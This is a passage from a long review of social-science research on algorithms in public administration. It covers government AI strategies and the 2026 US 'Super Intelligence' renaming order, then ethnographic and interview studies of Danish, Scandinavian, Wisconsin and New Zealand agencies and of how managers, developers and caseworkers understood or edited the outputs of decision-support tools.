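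An official vision can also be too vague to build. In AuroraAI, another Finnish programme, the state hoped to use its large stores of data to predict what individual people would need. It outsourced much of the programming to consulting companies, and one of the main companies withdrew because it could not tell what it was supposed to produce. A researcher who read only the programme's promises would have learned much about the government's hopes but very little about any software.

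### One platform with two purposes

The law-drafting statements concern automation in general. In *Algorithmic configurations in caring arrangements*, Trifuljesko and Ruckenstein (2024) studied a single system, Omaolo, a Finnish digital platform for health care and social welfare. They analysed blog posts documenting its development and found two different accounts of what it was for.

In one account, Omaolo is a "service engine" that standardises health and social services, bringing financial benefits that suit the goals of public administration. In the other, it is a "treatment facilitator" that helps professionals meet the needs of a particular person in a particular situation. Trifuljesko and Ruckenstein call these "configurations", meaning the distinct shapes that people give to both the technology and its users. They do not call them imaginaries, but the two accounts resemble the disagreement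 between the manager and the caseworker in the benefit office, and here both appear in the public record of one project.

The choice between a service engine and a treatment facilitator has practical consequences for the organisations that use Omaolo, their staff and the people who seek help. A manager who wants a service engine would probably judge Omaolo by its cost per case and see variation between patients' treatment as a fault. A nurse who wants a treatment facilitator might see the same variation as good care. Trifuljesko and Ruckenstein think the service engine might seem to undermine the collective basis of public services, whereas the treatment facilitator supports it.

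The type of text is one likely reason the blog posts contained two purposes while the statements on the Finnish law mostly expressed the authorities' interests. An authority that wants a law has to present a settled case, while people writing about a project in progress can describe several hopes for it. If this is right, researchers who read only laws and strategies will find the official account more uniform than it is. But blog posts about a public project are still publicity, and an idea that appears in one may never be built into the code.

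### National strategies

National AI strategies are the most public and general form of the official account. Bareis and Katzenbach treat them as a hybrid of policy and talk, because governments use them both to sketch a future society and to allocate research money and announce regulations. The researchers read all 14 documents closely without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes into building blocks, and looked at how the blocks combined into a story.

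The governments of all four countries tell much the same story. They first present AI as inevitable, either as a break with everything before it or as the next chapter in a glorious national past. In 2018, for example, an American official recalled how American oil had fuelled the world's industries and American medicine had conquered diseases. Governments then present AI as necessary because other countries are developing it too. The German government warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow", and the US Department of Defense linked failure to adopt AI to a lower standard of living. Finally, governments describe the outcome as uncertain, full of hopes and dangers, and the country as therefore needing leaders to guide it.

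Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the last step does not follow from the first. If AI is a historical force that nobody can stop, it's hard to see what a leader is supposed to decide. The inconsistency is still useful to politicians because it lets them treat the decision to adopt AI as already made while claiming credit for how the country adopts it. The manager's two sentences to the council make a similar argument, that automated renewal is coming to every office anyway and yet she deserves support for bringing it to this one.

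The governments envisaged considerably different futures. The German government concentrated on manufacturing and promised security, efficiency and sustainability, along with self-determination for every citizen. In France, Macron spoke of a moral responsibility to keep technology an instrument of freedom, and the strategy favoured fields such as early disease detection, care for areas with few doctors and emission-free transport. The first Trump administration wanted to empower the American worker and remove barriers to industry. The Chinese government expected AI to sense and forecast threats to public security, including changes in group psychology, and to play an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability".

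On public administration, the sharpest contrast is between the Chinese and German texts. The German text describes citizens as having freedoms that AI should support, while the Chinese text treats the population largely as something for the state to observe and keep stable. But these are differences in stated principles. German and Chinese job centres could buy similar scoring software, and a reader could not tell from the national strategies.

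Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that the strategies help to bring about the futures they describe, because governments commit large sums to them. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise this as a "lock-in", in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. The argument is plausible, but to confirm it researchers would have to track the spending for some years, and strategies change. Bareis and Katzenbach themselves note that the American approach shifted substantially after the 2016 election.

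In *The political imaginary of national AI strategies*, Paltieli pays more attention to the state's own use of AI. Several democratic governments explain in their strategies how public bodies should adopt the technology and use personal data ethically. Paltieli argues that these governments also make the political claim that AI can help democracies overcome some of their present difficulties, and that they invite citizens to picture a future "AI democracy". Citizens have a more active part in these strategies than in the Finnish statements, at least as people the government wants to persuade.

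### Responses to the EU's AI Act

A national strategy has one official author, but the European Commission's consultation on its draft AI Act drew responses from many organisations outside government. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 of these responses and, as Oldenburg and Papyshev report, found competing imaginaries on three matters: what AI fundamentally is and how it relates to society, politics and law; how far the law can or should guide technological progress; and how much lawmakers should intervene in scientific and technical debates. Different groups described their concerns differently, and they disagreed with lawmakers about what the characteristics of AI meant for regulation.

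The different subjects of the two laws explain some of the contrast with Finland. The Finnish reform concerned what authorities could do with their own systems, so authorities had the most to say. The AI Act affects companies that sell AI as well as organisations that use it, and both had reasons to argue about its basic definitions. Respondents to both consultations chose to take part, and someone like the cleaner would be unlikely to do so, although an organisation might speak for her.

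In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) follow the EU's approach from 2019 to 2025. They argue that the EU, though usually regarded as the strict regulator, reproduces technosolutionism, the habit of treating social problems as technical ones that a product can fix. They also see a structural tension between its binding AI Act of 2024 and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. If they are right, many of the disputes that Bakiner found may have been about how firmly to govern a future that few respondents doubted was desirable. Mager and Katzenbach's point about commodified imaginaries fits this case, since the shared assumptions would come partly from the companies that the EU regulates.

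### "Super Intelligence": American official language in 2025 and 2026

The American texts of the past year continue the theme of competition that Bareis and Katzenbach found in those of 2018. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order President Donald Trump issued in December 2025, begins by linking leadership in AI to national and economic security and to "dominance across many domains" (Federal Register, 2025). A further order, scheduled for publication in June 2026, combines "global AI dominance" with a plan to modernise government information systems and protect them from attack (Federal Register, 2026). The government's own software appears there mainly as something to defend against adversaries.

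Other policies concern which software the state may use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the administration's achievements a July 2025 order that bars the federal government from using AI models with ideological biases or social agendas. It also lists an action plan for removing regulations that slow AI down. Together, the texts present a good public algorithm as advanced, secure and politically acceptable to the administration. This is quite different from the Finnish emphasis on understandable and responsible administration.

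At a summit in July 2025, Trump said he disliked anything artificial and asked for a new name for artificial intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*). On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. According to the White House, today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, and the new term better captures their promise. Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy".

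The order uses the name Super Intelligence for what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a new definition.

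The old definition is so broad that a statistical profile predicting who will still be unemployed in a year would fit it about as well as the most advanced language model does. A federal agency may therefore have to call its ten-year-old scoring tool Super Intelligence, although the tool is no more capable than it was in August. AI companies usually use the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. If people already hesitate to question a computer's decision, as Esko and Koulu fear, a name like this could make them more hesitant.

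Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extends the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but leaves legal language and historical records unchanged. Giella found both the old and new terms on a State Department web page about supply chains. Half of the 12 projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

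This complicates document research in the United States. A researcher who searches federal texts for "artificial intelligence" will now miss many of the newest ones. One who counts uses of "Super Intelligence" may conclude that officials have come to admire the president's vision when they are just following the rule. A page that still says "AI" may just be out of date. Before the order, an agency's choice of words was at least modest evidence of how its staff thought about the technology, but that evidence is now weaker because the president has made the choice for them.

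## Fieldwork inside agencies: what developers, managers and staff make of the same system

Official texts show what an agency is willing to publish. To learn what developers argue about before a launch, or what caseworkers do with a system once it is in use, researchers have to spend time inside the agency. Ethnographers, who study people by spending long periods among them, sit in on meetings, watch staff at their desks and ask them about what they have just done. They have found disagreements like the one between the manager and the caseworker in the benefit office, and also that people developing the same algorithm may be building different things.

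### Several algorithms under one name

*A tool, connector, or data processor* (2026) is an ethnography of the development of an algorithm for child welfare administration in Denmark. It argues that the scientists and IT developers were making several versions of the algorithm at once: a docile tool in child welfare casework, a connector of data in the public data infrastructure, and a data processor in legal assessment. The article calls each of these settings an "algorithm-world", the set of relations in which one version of the algorithm can exist and act.

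The same division fits the renewal tool in the invented benefit office. The caseworker sees a list of held payments to work through and release. The technicians who maintain the link to the tax authority see a connection between two public databases, which works if the wage records arrive on time. The office's lawyer sees an operation on personal data and wants to know whether the office may compare the two figures. The first version depends on a caseworker with time to open files, the second on compatible databases and the third on a legal basis. This goes further than interpretive flexibility, because these people do different things with the tool as well as seeing it differently.

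According to the article, the Danish worlds partly coexist and partly conflict or cascade. In the benefit office they would coexist on most days, since the caseworker can release a payment without thinking about databases. They would conflict if the technicians wanted to import every detail of the wage records while the lawyer wanted the office to hold as little data as possible. A cascade might start if the lawyer allowed only monthly totals. The technicians would then drop the payment dates from the link, and as an unintended result the caseworker could no longer see that the cleaner's employer had paid late.

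All three Danish versions came from the people developing the system, so it is too simple to contrast a single developer view with a single user view. An algorithm-world consists of the relations that a version needs in order to work, whether or not anyone finds them desirable, so it is not quite a socio-technical imaginary. But the article treats these as potential worlds that the developers engineered along with the software, which brings the two ideas close together. A developer who builds a docile tool is presumably also picturing an office where caseworkers stay in charge.

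A conflict between worlds can stop a project. Ratner and Schrøder, in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, examined all four Danish attempts between 2017 and 2022 to develop algorithms for child protection. They relied mainly on documents and 39 interviews with project leaders, data scientists, municipal directors and others. None of the four organisations fully implemented its algorithm.

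One of the four, a research project called RISK, aimed to help social workers assess notifications, the reports that professionals and private citizens send when they are worried about a child. The researchers planned to use only data that social workers could already lawfully see, and they presented the algorithm as a support for human judgement. It would collect the same data points every time, which made it convenient for casework. A legal scholar objected that the law requires an authority to consider, for each child, which information to collect. The state attorney twice found that the team could test the algorithm on real cases, but the team no longer considered the legal basis solid enough and expected more public criticism, so it decided to use artificial cases in workshops instead.

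In Gladsaxe, a municipality that began its project in 2017, the managers mainly wanted the system to connect information held by different services. The leader of child protection services complained that the employment service would be the first to learn that a long-term unemployed woman was pregnant but had no way to pass this on. The municipality planned to merge such information with records of substance abuse, missed dental appointments and earlier notifications, so that it could offer families help before a child showed symptoms. The managers thought this protected privacy, because only the computer would process everyone's data and caseworkers would see only the families it picked out. Critics called this merging of records surveillance, and the municipality shelved the project after losing political support.

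### What each group expected of a caller-profiling system

Plesner and Justesen's *Digitalize and deny* describes nearly twelve months of fieldwork in 2018 and 2019 in the Unit, their name for one part of a large Scandinavian public organisation. Citizens who phoned the Unit entered their personal identification number. An algorithm then retrieved their data, assigned them a profile and displayed an icon for that profile on a caseworker's screen. The system was supposed to match each type of call with a caseworker who had the right skills, which would shorten both the calls and the wait.

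Plesner and Justesen interviewed eight caseworkers before and after the launch, along with two top managers, three office managers, two project managers and the data scientist responsible for the algorithm. They sat beside caseworkers for two full days before the launch and six afterwards, and listened to more than 200 calls in all. The Unit had satisfied staff, well-liked managers and several other digital projects, so general mismanagement probably does not explain what followed.

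The managers were excited about being first. One enjoyed the outside praise and believed that the employees were "getting a rush" from it. Another admitted that the Unit could not learn from others because nobody had done this before, and found that exciting too.

The data scientist had read all the project material but still had to find out exactly what problem his colleagues wanted to solve. He found their ideas for categorising citizens "loose", and little of the data they were pleased to have was usable. The working group began with a long list of proxies, or data that might indicate why someone was calling, but technical and legal limits forced it to shorten the list. When Plesner and Justesen asked a manager and another member of the group how the algorithm weighted the data, the two discussed it at length before one said, "I cannot explain how," and the other agreed.

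The caseworkers expected much less. One, whose team had won a contest to choose the icons, thought an icon might give her a second or two to prepare for a call, or might put her on her guard. Another liked the idea of matching citizens with the right caseworker but expected to receive every category himself because his skills were so broad. A third, who was thinking of resigning, liked the idea of knowing your customers but said he could look at a caller's data and form an opinion in two seconds. None of the three expected the system to change their work much or asked how accurate it was.

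Many of the managers' hopes for the project concerned the Unit's reputation and future, while the caseworkers were thinking about the next phone call. This fits the earlier finding from research on imaginaries at different scales that local visions stay closer to everyday experience. Because their concerns differed, a caseworker could be disappointed by the icons without doubting the managers' vision.

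### Icons, magnets and shorter calls

After the launch, caseworkers often did not notice the icons. When they did, they rarely followed the instructions for talking to that type of caller. Some did not know which types of call the system was supposed to send them, and one guessed wrong. Frustrated managers described some staff as "resistant to change". Nobody noticed that the algorithm was inactive on some workstations until months later, when a manager sat next to a caseworker and saw no icon appear for any of her calls.

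The matching had problems too. A whiteboard with magnetic name tags was meant to show who was taking which calls. When a caseworker showed it to the researchers, it still listed someone who was ill and someone who had gone home, and it did not allow for holidays. In practice, staff moved people between phone lines by talking across the open-plan office.

Managers' tendency to blame staff also appears outside the Unit. Pors, Pedersen and Kirkegaard, in *Drømmen om datadrevet velfærd* ("The dream of data-driven welfare"), observed Danish municipal managers and consultants' presentations during work to introduce AI into employment services. The "data dreams" they describe included the criticism that frontline staff served citizens poorly because their judgement rested too much on human experience, personal coping strategies and professional interests. A manager who already holds this view is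 likely to blame the caseworker for an ignored icon.

Then the calls became shorter. At a weekly meeting, a team leader showed a graph of the fall in average call time, on a slide that included the words "loud applause", and asked the caseworkers what they were doing differently. They could not think of anything. They said that unusually many people had called about matters for another unit, and that they had quickly passed those calls on. Some caseworkers thought the algorithm slowed them down. Others told Plesner and Justesen that their calls were shorter because the system now matched them with the right citizens, or because the more difficult calls were going to colleagues.

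These explanations are incompatible, and the graph did not show which was right. A comparison with workstations where the algorithm was off might have helped, but the Unit had not known there were any. Plesner and Justesen went back to their notes on the calls and found that the icon rarely matched what the caller wanted. The algorithm had also put many calls in a vague "other" category. Better matching therefore seems unlikely to have shortened the calls, though the tally does not prove that the misdirected calls were the only cause.

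### How different views kept the project going

Several people in the Unit had already seen that something was wrong. They responded in different ways, but none of their responses led to a decision to stop.

| Who | What the person noticed | What he or she made of it |
|---|---|---|
| A manager on the project | The project group's own observations of calls did not match the algorithm's categories | The group had perhaps been infatuated with the project and should learn more about reality before the next version |
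| The same manager, at the meeting about the tally | The algorithm classed most calls as "unknown" | Citizens' questions are too varied to guess |
| A caseworker | An icon failed to appear | She had probably picked up the phone too quickly |
| A trainee in the project group | The system might be needlessly complex and a waste of money | It was there to stay, and changing the organisation's culture mattered more |

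The manager who spoke of infatuation then described a plan to apply for funding for a "version 2.0" that would extend the algorithm to other areas. The argument was that using it on more phone lines would create value, partly by producing a larger analysis of the citizens.

Plesner and Justesen call this pattern "pluralistic collective ignorance". By ignorance they mean a form of denial in which people notice a problem but do not act on what it implies. It is collective because almost everyone contributed to it, and pluralistic because they did so in different ways and for different reasons. They intend the concept to replace two familiar explanations, groupthink and deliberate blindness by managers. Their account also includes objects such as the graphs and icons, which gave people something to be pleased about. The caseworker from the winning team said that seeing an icon made her happy,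 and when the researchers asked why, she mentioned the contest.

Mismatched frames had caused difficulties at the consulting firm Orlikowski and Gash studied, but in the Unit a mismatch helped the project survive. Managers considered it a success because of the statistics, and some caseworkers did because they felt better prepared. The sceptics expected no effect on their own work, so they had little reason to object. Hardly anyone had to reconcile these accounts until the researchers presented their tally.

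The staff did share one assumption, that they should never abandon a disappointing digital project. Plesner and Justesen relate this to the popular slogan "digitalize or die". They do not use the term "imaginary", but the belief meets much of Jasanoff's definition. The wider organisation had set aside money for digital projects, managers toured the Unit with a PowerPoint "roadshow", and people who disagreed about the icons still accepted the future the icons were supposed to bring.

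Plesner and Justesen's rejection of deliberate blindness is less convincing. The managers had prestige and possible funding at stake, and few people would tell a visiting researcher that they were keeping quiet for those reasons. Plesner and Justesen rely on interactions and people's own explanations, so they can show that many forms of denial existed but can't rule out a strategic one. They also accept that persistence is sometimes sensible, since nobody can know in advance whether a troubled project will succeed.

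Two of the Danish child-protection projects ended differently. One municipality, which Ratner and Schrøder call Y, developed an algorithm to find notifications in an email inbox and mark the urgent ones. The project manager introduced it to caseworkers as a new colleague, "Naomi Notifications", who was still more like an intern but would improve with their feedback. The caseworkers saw it as a search function, like the one in a word processor, and saw no reason to train it. It later began to mark emails incorrectly. A European court ruling on American cloud services had already prevented the municipality from extending it to other departments. In 2022, a new manager asked what it cost and learned that the municipality was paying 40,000 kroner a year for something that made no difference. The municipality then stopped using it.

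Municipality X had a similar system. Its accuracy was low and caseworkers did not trust it, but the municipality kept it running in the background, where it could not influence decisions. Managers there valued it as a way to learn about AI and to keep expertise in the IT department. The new manager in Y may have found it easier to treat the algorithm as an ordinary expense because someone else had started it.

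### When staff change the scores

Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) is a two-year study of a private non-profit agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin and has to use the state's algorithms. A caseworker in the Unit could ignore an icon, but at this agency scores affected where a child lived and how much money the foster parents received. Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the researchers then interviewed 20 members of staff.

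One of the algorithms uses the 104-item Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). The designers of CANS intended it to help the people around a child discuss the child's needs in a structured way. The algorithm uses the answers to recommend mental health services, set the level of foster care on a scale from one to five, and calculate the payment to foster parents. Policymakers expected this to distribute money fairly and to reduce costs over time, because children who received good care would later need less.

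Many CANS users had another purpose in mind. Some foster parents saw it as a way to negotiate their pay. One supervisor described parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next, whatever that child's needs. Caseworkers exaggerated a child's needs on CANS when the payment was too low, in order to keep good foster homes, which were scarce. A clinical therapist wanted it to remain a means of communication, and pointed out that children in therapy often behave worse before they get better, which would appear in the scores as a decline.

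Staff also changed scores to make up for what the algorithm left out. One consultant described a child who became severely depressed every year around the holidays, so a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so the staff raised the scores in advance. When the algorithm recommended a type of placement with no vacancies, they altered the scores to fit an available place, even if it was poorly equipped for the child.

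Saxena and Guha describe this partly as gaming and partly as "repair work", the extra labour of making a badly fitting system function. A program director at the agency rejected the term "gaming". She argued that government policy is always contradictory and that staff exist to interpret it, so if they were gaming the algorithm they would be "gaming all policy". Her argument is close to Lipsky's view of street-level bureaucrats, but she was also claiming the authority that the algorithm was supposed to remove.

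Because of the edited scores, the agency sent some children to therapy they did not need, and its data no longer gave a reliable picture of children's mental health. Data specialists knew of cases in which payments had kept rising, the opposite of what policymakers had expected. But the official design also had a perverse effect, because foster parents who helped a child improve received less money at the next six-monthly assessment.

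A count of overrides would miss most of this, because staff changed the input before the software made its recommendation. In the records they appeared to comply, so the software concealed their discretion, as Jorna and Wagenaar also found in their study.

The same staff accepted another tool, 7ei, which the agency had developed itself. Teams use it to score a case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the support available to caregivers, and then follow the scores over time. It doesn't make predictions or set payments. The agency trained its staff in the theory behind the tool, brought in specialists, and held meetings in which experienced staff worked through cases with new colleagues. One supervisor said she got the most out of the conversations.

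The contrast suggests that these caseworkers disliked a score that took decisions away from them and that they considered wrong, rather than scoring children in general. However, the two tools differ in so many ways that Saxena and Guha cannot show which difference mattered. If the state began to calculate payments from 7ei, staff might well start editing those scores too. The evidence that 7ei leads to better outcomes for families comes from staff of the agency that created it. Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, the people who deal with families directly.

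Interest in such tools has grown since. FREOPP, an American think tank that supports them, reports that in March 2026 the federal agency responsible for child welfare published a brief on the opportunities of predictive risk modelling. Newer research suggests that caseworkers use such scores selectively. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores.

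### The customs officer's nose

The people expected to act on an algorithm may have no part in designing it. Jørgensen (2021), in *Becoming Data-Driven?*, followed an attempt by the Danish Customs and Tax Administration to use machine learning to choose which imported packages officers should inspect for tax fraud. In a 2016 presentation, a senior manager promised that spending 20–40 million kroner on new technology and projects, including this one, could bring in 2–3 billion. The manager also announced that the administration would become "data-driven", but its head of data analysis told Jørgensen that he disliked the expression and thought it needed defining.

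In May 2017 Jørgensen attended a workshop with three data scientists and four system monitors, who manage the rules in the existing software for selecting packages. No customs officers attended. A data scientist explained that the system monitors were the project's "customers", since they knew about the data and IT systems. He also said that he had spent 90% of his time on the project preparing data and setting up the analysis, and about 5% writing code.

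Late in the workshop, a system monitor said it would help customs officers to know why the algorithm had chosen a package. After a silence, a data scientist replied that such algorithms were hard to explain, but that the team was working on a second one that could explain the first. Nobody asked what sort of explanation an officer would need. The system monitor later tapped his nose and told Jørgensen that the question was how to make "the nose of the customs officers" part of the system.

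The officers had other worries. One recalled that they used to receive a list of everything on board a plane and could spot an implausible item, such as a plastic bunny addressed to a Mr Jensen. They could still ask for the lists, but these always arrived at night. At Copenhagen airport in July 2018, Jørgensen watched officers inspect a truck full of logs, the day after colleagues had found cigarettes hidden in a similar load. The officers scanned the outermost log, shone a torch into the back and let the driver go within ten minutes. They wanted to rent the warehouse next door, where they could have unloaded the truck.

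The data scientists, system monitors and officers therefore saw the problem differently. The data scientists thought it was that data did not yet flow between departments. The system monitors worried that officers would not know what to look for, and the officers lacked the space and staff to search properly. More accurate software would not have helped the officers see behind the first row of logs. Poor inspections can also make the software worse, because the new model was to learn from the results of earlier inspections, and a truck with undiscovered cigarettes would be recorded as compliant.

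Officers eventually inspected some of the packages with high risk scores and found no fraud in most of them. This was a weak test, because most packages chosen by other methods may also have contained nothing illegal, and Jørgensen gives no rate for comparison. By the time of the inspections, a new manager had arrived with instructions to close the project, and an employee in the customs department believed it had moved to another IT department.

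Elsewhere in the tax administration, Jørgensen found that managers' ideal taxpayer was the "no-touch customer", who files everything online without help. Staff were supposed to teach callers to use the online system, but they sometimes filled in the forms for people who could not manage. They were embarrassed about this and felt they were doing "more than they should", although those taxpayers could not have delivered their data without them. An official count of online returns would still treat these cases as successful self-service.

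### Checking words against practice

Several caseworkers in the Unit said that the algorithm was usually right, and Plesner and Justesen could compare those statements with the calls they had heard. Interviews alone would not have allowed this comparison, and documents alone would have yielded only the diagrams and the graph. Their interviews before and after the launch also show that some people were indifferent to the icons from the beginning, which would be hard to establish from memories collected a year later.

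Observation is also useful when people do not recognise the thing a researcher is asking about. Saxena and Guha's interviewees all knew the CANS assessment, but it looked like the forms social workers had used for decades, and they did not readily think of its automated parts as an algorithm. They might have had little to say if asked for their opinion of "the algorithm", but Saxena had already seen in meetings what frustrated them and could ask about that.

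Fieldworkers depend on managers to let them in, which affects which projects they see. Plesner and Justesen chose the Unit for its ambitious digital projects, so its staff were probably more optimistic than those of an average office. The two researchers felt awkward about presenting an unflattering analysis to people who had welcomed them. Jørgensen could follow the risk-score project because the head of data analysis was curious about its relationship with other departments. The new manager then advised him to study something else, but he kept in touch with the participants. Otherwise, his account would have ended before anyone tested the algorithm.

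Promises of anonymity make people more willing to admit that they edit scores or cannot explain their own system, but they also make the findings harder to check. Outsiders cannot compare Plesner and Justesen's account with the Unit's budget, or find out whether version 2.0 worked. Saxena and Guha name the state but not the agency. Ratner and Schrøder could disguise two municipalities, but Gladsaxe and RISK had been in the news too much to disguise, so readers can look up what other people wrote about them.

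The number of sites is small, and the same algorithm may take a different form in another office. Koustrup, in *Databasering i socialt arbejde*, used material from eight Danish local governments that were introducing the same screening tool for children in foster care, and found that the tool took distinct forms depending on how each organisation embedded it. A researcher who studied only one of them could have mistaken a local arrangement for a property of the tool. The fieldwork in the Unit and the customs department also dates from 2017 to 2019, before caseworkers could ask a language model to summarise a file. A system that writes fluent explanations may be harder to ignore than an icon.

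Citizens appear in most of this research only as cases or voices. Saxena and Guha did not speak to any parents or foster children, which they name as a limitation. Plesner and Justesen listened to more than 200 callers but interviewed none of them, and a caller in the wrong category may not have known that the categories existed.

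## Interviews: how managers and caseworkers describe an algorithm's purpose

A year of fieldwork usually covers one office. Interviews cover more offices in less time, and they reach directors and department heads whom a visitor to a job centre would seldom meet. But an interviewer hears only what people are willing to tell a stranger, often at work, about a tool they may have commissioned, may have to put up with or may never have used. So interviews are good evidence of how people want to describe an algorithm's purpose, but weaker evidence of what they do with it.

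In interviews in several countries, managers and caseworkers have said in similar terms that the software should support the staff, but they meant rather different things by this.

### What New Zealand's managers meant by support

McIntyre (2019), in *Exploring Public Sector Managers’ Motivations in Deploying Decision Support Tools*, asked why managers give such tools to front-line staff. Between January and August 2018, McIntyre interviewed 13 senior managers, some more than once. Most worked at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits and helps people return to work. The study focuses on two of the ministry's tools.

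The client service matching tool, introduced in 2017, assigns each client to one of five streams before a caseworker has met them. The streams range from light general management to intensive help. Fixed rules first establish which stream suits a client. A statistical model then compares the client with similar people from the past and estimates how likely each stream is to lead to a good outcome. One intensive service had too little data for such a model, so there the tool predicts how much each client will cost in benefits over a lifetime and gives priority to those with the highest predicted cost. The tool repeats this process every week.

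Caseworkers use the menu of services, on trial from July 2018, during the appointment. Previously, they had to remember which local services existed and who was eligible for them, and many kept referring people to the few they knew. The tool checks the client's record against each provider's rules and shows a shortlist, from which the caseworker and the client choose.

McIntyre tested whether managers deploy digital tools to save money, monitor staff or improve the client's experience. The managers cited saving money and improving the client's experience, but denied wanting to monitor their staff. One said that caseworkers "have skills that can be augmented by analytic techniques". McIntyre concludes that managers use the tools to support discretion rather than curtail it.

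The menu fits this conclusion quite well. The matching tool fits less easily, since by McIntyre's own description it removes human decision-making from triage. The managers reasonably answered that nobody could sort some 250,000 clients by hand. Caseworkers can also recommend a client for a different stream at a later appointment. Even so, the tool determines whom they see and how intensively they can help, and any discretion the menu supports begins only after that.

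One manager said that caseworkers had been under pressure to understand every client and every service completely. Now, the manager said, the tool's menu lists the services and "your job is to put people in those services". The manager meant this as a relief, but a caseworker who was proud of knowing the local services might feel that it diminished their job.

The managers' other motive, money, was just as ambiguous. About 5% of the ministry's spending goes on administration and the other 95% on benefits and other support for clients, so large savings would have to come from people needing less support in future. Almost all the managers said that cost was only a stand-in for well-being, chosen because the ministry's data recorded it consistently. "It was never about spend," said one. But one interviewee described a positive outcome as a client who is more independent and "needs less support".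 Under that definition, a manager never has to choose between the client and the budget, and a person who gives up claiming could count as a success just like one who finds a job.

McIntyre offers two possible explanations for this. The managers may have come to regard lower spending as good in itself, or earlier reforms may have left them with data systems that record little besides costs. Interviews with managers cannot show which is right. McIntyre promised the managers anonymity and checked their answers against press releases, departmental documents and media reports, but did not interview the caseworkers. The study is therefore evidence that managers intended to support discretion, but the caseworkers might have described the result differently.

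### What drives agency leaders in the United States

*Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people: six agency leaders, six research and development staff, two front-line leaders and only two front-line workers. "Studying up" is the anthropologist Laura Nader's name for research on people who hold power. The researchers identified 19 American state, city and county agencies that had used or considered AI tools in human services, and three took part.

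The leaders' decisions depended on more than a tool's accuracy. One agency had developed a risk score to help staff screen reports of child maltreatment, but a director stopped it. According to the manager of the development team, the director had dealt with child services as a teenage parent from a minority, and wondered what the algorithm would have done to the family. The manager, thinking about the tool's output, considered the objection mistaken because the score would have been extremely low, but the director was imagining the tool from a parent's position. This is only the manager's account, but it shows that an agency's leaders can also have personal experience of being the subject of a case.

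Most participants wanted their agency to use more AI. Leaders and developers described their efforts to "convince" front-line staff, who they thought feared for their jobs or had picked up a mystical idea of machine learning from the media. One developer complained that the worry remained however often the team explained that the tool was meant to inform decisions.

The front-line staff who had piloted such tools gave other reasons. One said that a tool is only as good as its data, and that somebody has to make sure people enter the data consistently. This worker was tired of hearing that it isn't hard to push a button, and compared the accumulating small tasks to "death by a 1,000 cuts". Front-line staff also wanted a say in what the model should predict and whether they could depart from its predictions, but the agencies mostly brought them in for the pilot, after developers had made these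 choices. One worker reported that colleagues ran the tool as a formality, without evaluating it.

A leader who wrongly thinks that staff are afraid of algorithms will give them another presentation about algorithms, when the staff want fewer boxes to fill in. The managers of the Scandinavian call-profiling system, who described some staff as resistant to change, may have made this mistake.

Early involvement might not have satisfied the American workers either. *Unpacking the digitalisation of public services* (Andersson, Hallin and Ivory, 2021) followed a Swedish municipality where staff who processed benefit applications helped design software that would take over part of their work. The staff still could not prevent changes they expected to harm their role or the service, because the project treated the software's requirements as fixed and the work had to change to suit them.

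American leaders also told Kawakami and colleagues about pressure from outside their agencies. In one city, a council member noticed that a tool for assessing road conditions was directing investment to some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked the supplier to explain, it refused because the information was proprietary. A leader there said companies had stated outright that being ethical was not profitable. Elsewhere, lawyers had advised agencies against building new tools because an opponent might use the output against them in a lawsuit. One leader avoided lawyers, believing they considered only the risks and never the benefit to families.

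Some of the sharpest criticism came from a researcher on a development team, who said that agencies choose the outcomes that interest them, and that colleagues were tired of hearing the objection "This seems to be all about us". The six leaders and six developers therefore do not form a single camp. The contrast with front-line staff is plausible but needs a larger study, because it rests on only four people, recruited through an agency contact.

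### What IT heads and developers add

*Technological frames, CIOs, and Artificial Intelligence in public administration* (Criado and de Zarate-Alcarazo, 2022) surveyed the heads of IT departments in Spain's largest local governments. Using the concept of technological frames, it found that the IT heads tended to focus on AI's technical features and often overlooked some of the social, political and ethical challenges.

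The head of an IT department may still regard ethics as important but consider it somebody else's job. This is a problem if nobody has that job, and the same American city leader who complained about suppliers said that official guidance on AI often assumes roles, such as an algorithmic auditor, that many cities do not have. If Spanish cities also lack these roles, the IT department's technical view could easily become the view of the whole city government.

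Developers sometimes see a purpose in an algorithm that neither managers nor caseworkers mention. For *Talking About Algorithms*, Geirbo and Røste (2023) interviewed five developers, product managers and caseworkers at Norway's Labour and Welfare Administration who had worked on a decision-support system for the benefit paid to parents caring for a sick child. Applications had risen sharply when schools and kindergartens closed during the pandemic, and the agency wanted to process them faster. A product manager described the system as a series of checks, such as whether the applicant applied in time, whether there is information from a doctor, and whether the person is an employee or self-employed.

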